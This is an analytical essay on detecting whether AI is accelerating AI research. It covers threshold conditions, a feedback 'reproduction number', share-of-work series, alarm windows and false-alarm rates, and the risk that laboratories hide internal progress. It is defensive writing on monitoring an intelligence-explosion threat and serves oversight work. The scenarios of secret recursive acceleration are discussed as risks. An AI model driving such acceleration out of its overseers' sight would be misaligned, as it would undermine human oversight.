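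They set ρ to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate ε_C at 6.5. The condition requires ε_R to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

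To estimate the actual figure, they used the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in output from AI. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

That is mildly reassuring, but I wouldn't rely on it, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves call the calculation very rough. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If AI had given no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent return would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the efficiency gain at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort,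 ρ would then be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%.

However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower ρ and raise the threshold.

An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times cheaper reduces the total from 100 to 50.5, so progress stalls after one doubling. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Shortages of data, chips for experiments or human judgement could end an acceleration in a similar way. Two of the group, both at METR, wrote in a note about the paper that the evidence for any of these limits was not overwhelming and that they couldn't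 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The numerator is a multiplied by χ. Here a is the amount by which a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that gain left after testing, review, training and deployment. The denominator, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, while if it is below 1, the effect fades over successive cycles.

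For example, if a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the number is 0.75. If a company then speeds up its review process so that χ rises to 0.8, the number becomes 1.2, and the loop crosses the threshold even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

Crossing it may be invisible at first. Close to the threshold, a small gain grows at a yearly rate of about

$$\lambda \approx \frac{v\sigma(\mathcal{R}_{AI}-1)}{1+v\sigma\mathcal{R}_{AI}\tau}$$

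where v is the current pace of progress and τ is the time an improvement takes to return as better research. With vσ at 0.1 a year, a half-year cycle and a reproduction number of 1.05, the rate is about 0.5% a year, which no benchmark could pick up. Rapid progress can also occur below the threshold, because more money and more chips raise v without changing the reproduction number.

In Burtsev's simulations, strong feedback shortens the interval between human-level AI and far more capable AI from 72 years to 0.45 years, or about five months. These aren't forecasts, because he chose the parameters to illustrate different patterns, but they show how short an alarm's delay might need to be. The code data are reported late, so the figure for the quarter in which AI reached human level would appear three to six months later, when AI might already be far more capable.

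A single company's records might not show that the threshold had been crossed. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other through papers, tools and staff who change jobs. Their combined number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is above the threshold, but each would correctly report that its own loop was below it.

### Which of these quantities a share series can supply

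| Quantity | What a share series offers |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | nothing |
| Division of research spending between people and computing power | nothing; this needs company accounts |
| Research effort gained per step in capability (ε_R) | a rough estimate, if the unit is former hours |
| Fraction of AI's gains that survive the pipeline (χ) | one stage of it, from merge rates |
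| Length of the development cycle (τ) | nothing, though release dates are a guide |
| Rate at which research gets harder (σ) | nothing |
| Gains passed between organisations | at best, the dates when tools spread |

Public code gives a hint about χ. The gap in merge rates between AI-assisted pull requests and others had almost closed by the second quarter of 2026, which suggests less waste at one step. Merge rates don't measure the later steps, in which a merged change has to improve an actual model.

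A share series could help more with estimating ε_R, which Cunningham and colleagues call the hardest of the three quantities to measure. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people, and its share of former hours rises from 60% to 70% while the best model gains three points on the capabilities index. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up rises from 2.17 to 2.70, or 7.5% per index point. A rise in share from 80% to 90% over the same three points would give 14% per index point, close to the 15% threshold. If the final share were actually 88% instead of 90%, the increase would be only 10% per index point.

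Even this estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that research depends only on labour. Experiments also need chips, so doubling researchers' speed doesn't double the number of experiments they can run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple way to learn more about this limit, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

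### Evidence that fits opposite forecasts

Even good data may not be enough to predict what is coming. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's workshop, describes four ways automation might go. The middle column of the table lists what each would imply for AI's share.

| Course of events | AI's share of today's tasks | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | rises towards 100% | keeps accelerating |
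| Fizzle | rises towards 100% | levels off as further gains get harder |
| Amdahl's law | levels off at the tasks AI can't do | somewhat faster |
| Expanding pie | rises, while people take on new kinds of task | possibly very fast |

An explosion and a fizzle produce the same share curve, so a share series couldn't be used to distinguish between them, though it could help distinguish either one from a lasting bottleneck.

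Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants could explain away contrary evidence whether they expected fast or slow progress. If AI struggled with a simple task, those expecting fast progress could blame the software around the model and expect a quick fix. If AI took over more tasks, those expecting slow progress could reply that these were the ones that were easy to specify and check, and that progress would stall later. The workshop therefore concluded that extreme scenarios might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

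I think this is right about the forecasts but too pessimistic about what data can do. Before each release, the maintainer could ask people on both sides what AI share of, say, experiment design they expect in a year, and what value would change their minds. Some of them would then be clearly wrong, and it is much harder to explain a result away after committing to a prediction.

Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly AI moves through four stages of research work: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. If the second stage took 18 months and the third took nine, that would give some warning of the fourth. However, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two stages, and they expect little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation. They class records of how companies use AI as trailing indicators, because capability comes before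 use. Hiring data could lag even further, since a company might sideline its researchers before it stopped employing them.

### Setting a threshold

An alarm can trigger a decision only if someone has set a threshold in advance. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about such "red lines" for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Opinion was split, and even supporters saw problems. One problem was how to specify a red line. A forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual danger. A rule to stop when AI writes 90% of the code is easy to check, but a laboratory could reach that share by generating throwaway scripts.

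Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Another worry was timing, since a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Several sceptics preferred mandatory reporting to fixed limits. The sample wasn't random (the interviewers had invited 182 people), so the reasons are more informative than the proportions.

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a note by the research organisation Forethought, treats AI that could triple the pace of software progress as dangerous, and a doubling as the warning sign. It measures pace by how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of fixed capability falls. If that requirement used to halve every year, the warning sign would be an eightfold fall, or three years' worth of progress, within 18 months. An AI laboratory would then pause development unless it had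 strong protections in place, such as security against theft by governments and outside approval of major decisions.

The 18-month window prevents a lucky few months from causing a false alarm, but it also delays the warning. Suppose the pace of progress suddenly triples. After t months, the previous 18 months contain 3t + (18 − t) months' worth of progress, which reaches the threshold of 36 when t = 9. The laboratory would have worked at the dangerous pace for nine months before the warning. If AI is very likely to be the cause, Forethought allows a shorter rule of one year's progress in six months, which would take three months to respond to the same jump.

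The six-month rule is more prone to false alarms than the 18-month rule. Suppose each measurement has a standard error equal to 0.3 years of normal progress, which gives the difference between two measurements a standard error of 0.42 years. At the normal pace, six months brings half a year of progress. The six-month rule goes off at one year of progress, which is 1.2 standard errors higher, so chance alone would set it off in about 12% of checks. With a check every two months, as the note recommends, that is about seven false alarms a decade. For the 18-month rule, the chance of a false alarm is about one in 5,000 per check.

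Forethought acknowledges that neither window is fast enough to catch a very sudden jump, so it adds a second alarm based on tests of AI research tasks. If a model can't do five out of ten such tasks by itself, the laboratory can argue that the model won't greatly accelerate progress. Capability tests like these, which Chan and colleagues also class as leading indicators, can warn before anyone has put the model to work.

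The share of alarms that are false depends on the error rates and on how rare the danger is. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Spread evenly over about 13 quarters, that is a little under 2% a quarter. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of real cases and goes off by mistake in 5% of other quarters. In 1,000 quarters with 20 real cases, it would go off correctly 16 times and by mistake 49 times.

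An alarm that is right one time in four is a good reason to send auditors into a company for a month, but a poor reason to halt its research. The first response to a share series should therefore be quick and limited, with more drastic steps reserved for what the auditors find. Requiring two high quarters in a row would reduce false alarms less than it seems to, because the most common errors persist from one quarter to the next. For example, if a coding tool starts to sign its work by default, the share will be too high compared with earlier figures both in that quarter and in the next.

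Anthropic already has a threshold close to Forethought's warning sign. SiliconANGLE quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In August 2026, the company judged that it hadn't reached this threshold, but it was less confident than before. Benzinga reports that this was because Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements in its models. The tests were therefore becoming less useful as the pace of progress approached the threshold.

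METR's October estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval is treated as a range of probabilities, there was roughly a 40% chance that the true pace was already above 2. A rule to act when the best estimate exceeds 2 would not have triggered action, but a rule to act unless the company can show that the pace is below 2 would have. Choosing between these rules matters more here than making the estimate more precise, and it is better to choose before the estimate arrives. A public series would require the same choice, with more uncertainty about hidden AI use.

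### Laboratories that stop publishing

The series can give early warning only if its data remain available. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reasons were that releasing such a model would help competitors and that chips serving customers can't also run research. Toner and colleagues describe the worst case, in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems start to act in the world.

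Commercial pressure discourages secrecy. In ten of the interviews, researchers pointed out that companies need revenue and have to impress investors, which is easier with a released model. But a company could sell a weaker version and keep the best one for internal use, and its public code and papers would look much the same as before.

A series can fall because a laboratory stops reporting. Suppose the leading laboratories account for 20% of the recorded work and have an AI share of 60%, while everyone else has a share of 20%. The average is 28%. If the leaders stop reporting, it drops to 20%, perhaps in the same quarter that their AI use rises most. The maintainer should keep the missing laboratories in the total and give a range. Their share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average could be anywhere from 16% to 36%.

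A missing report could also count as a warning sign. Treating it as "no change" rewards a company for withholding bad news, so a missed report should lead to the same inquiry as a high figure. Many of these inquiries would find nothing, because companies also have innocent reasons to publish less, such as protecting trade secrets. That is tolerable if the inquiries are confidential and short.

Outsiders have other ways to watch a silent laboratory. METR reports that, for its spring 2026 study of risks inside AI companies, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about their use (*Progress Report*, 2026). A company that wanted to hide an acceleration could decline such access. Rivals can also estimate how many chips a laboratory has, and that number used to limit how fast it could progress. Forethought warns that this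 check fails in the case that matters, when better software produces rapid progress on the same chips.

### Measuring progress directly

Algorithmic efficiency, the quantity behind Forethought's alarm, is a more direct measure of acceleration than any share is. If reaching a fixed test score took 90 units of computing power last year and takes 30 this year, efficiency has tripled. Wider use of AI tools doesn't change efficiency unless it leads to better algorithms. Toner and colleagues report that some companies already track algorithmic efficiency.

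Outsiders find it much harder. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent efficiency gains that range from threefold to tenfold a year, and say that training compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, but an outsider's comparison of two models' training compute is off by a factor of two. The measured gain could be from 1.5-fold to sixfold, or 0.4 to 1.6 times the true pace. Over three years, the same error would give 0.8 to 1.2 times the true pace. Outsiders can therefore measure the pace reasonably well over a long period, but such measurements would come too slowly to be much use in an emergency.

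The result also depends on the size of the models. One study they cite found that training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. An outside group that can afford only small training runs would miss much of the progress at the frontier. The laboratories could solve both problems by publishing how much computing power they used to train each new model, which is one of the first items on Cunningham and colleagues' list of requests.

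Efficiency figures don't show why progress sped up, but a share series can help explain it. Suppose a laboratory's efficiency gains go from threefold to ninefold a year, which is a doubling of the pace. If its research staff had tripled and AI's share of their former hours had stayed at 20%, hiring would be the more likely cause. If the staff had barely grown and AI's share had gone from 20% to 60%, AI would be the first explanation to check. Forethought's rule requires the faster pace to be "plausibly due to AI", and Forethought suggests staff surveys and randomised trials to settle doubtful cases. An audited share of hours, published for the same months as the efficiency figures, would be a third source of evidence.
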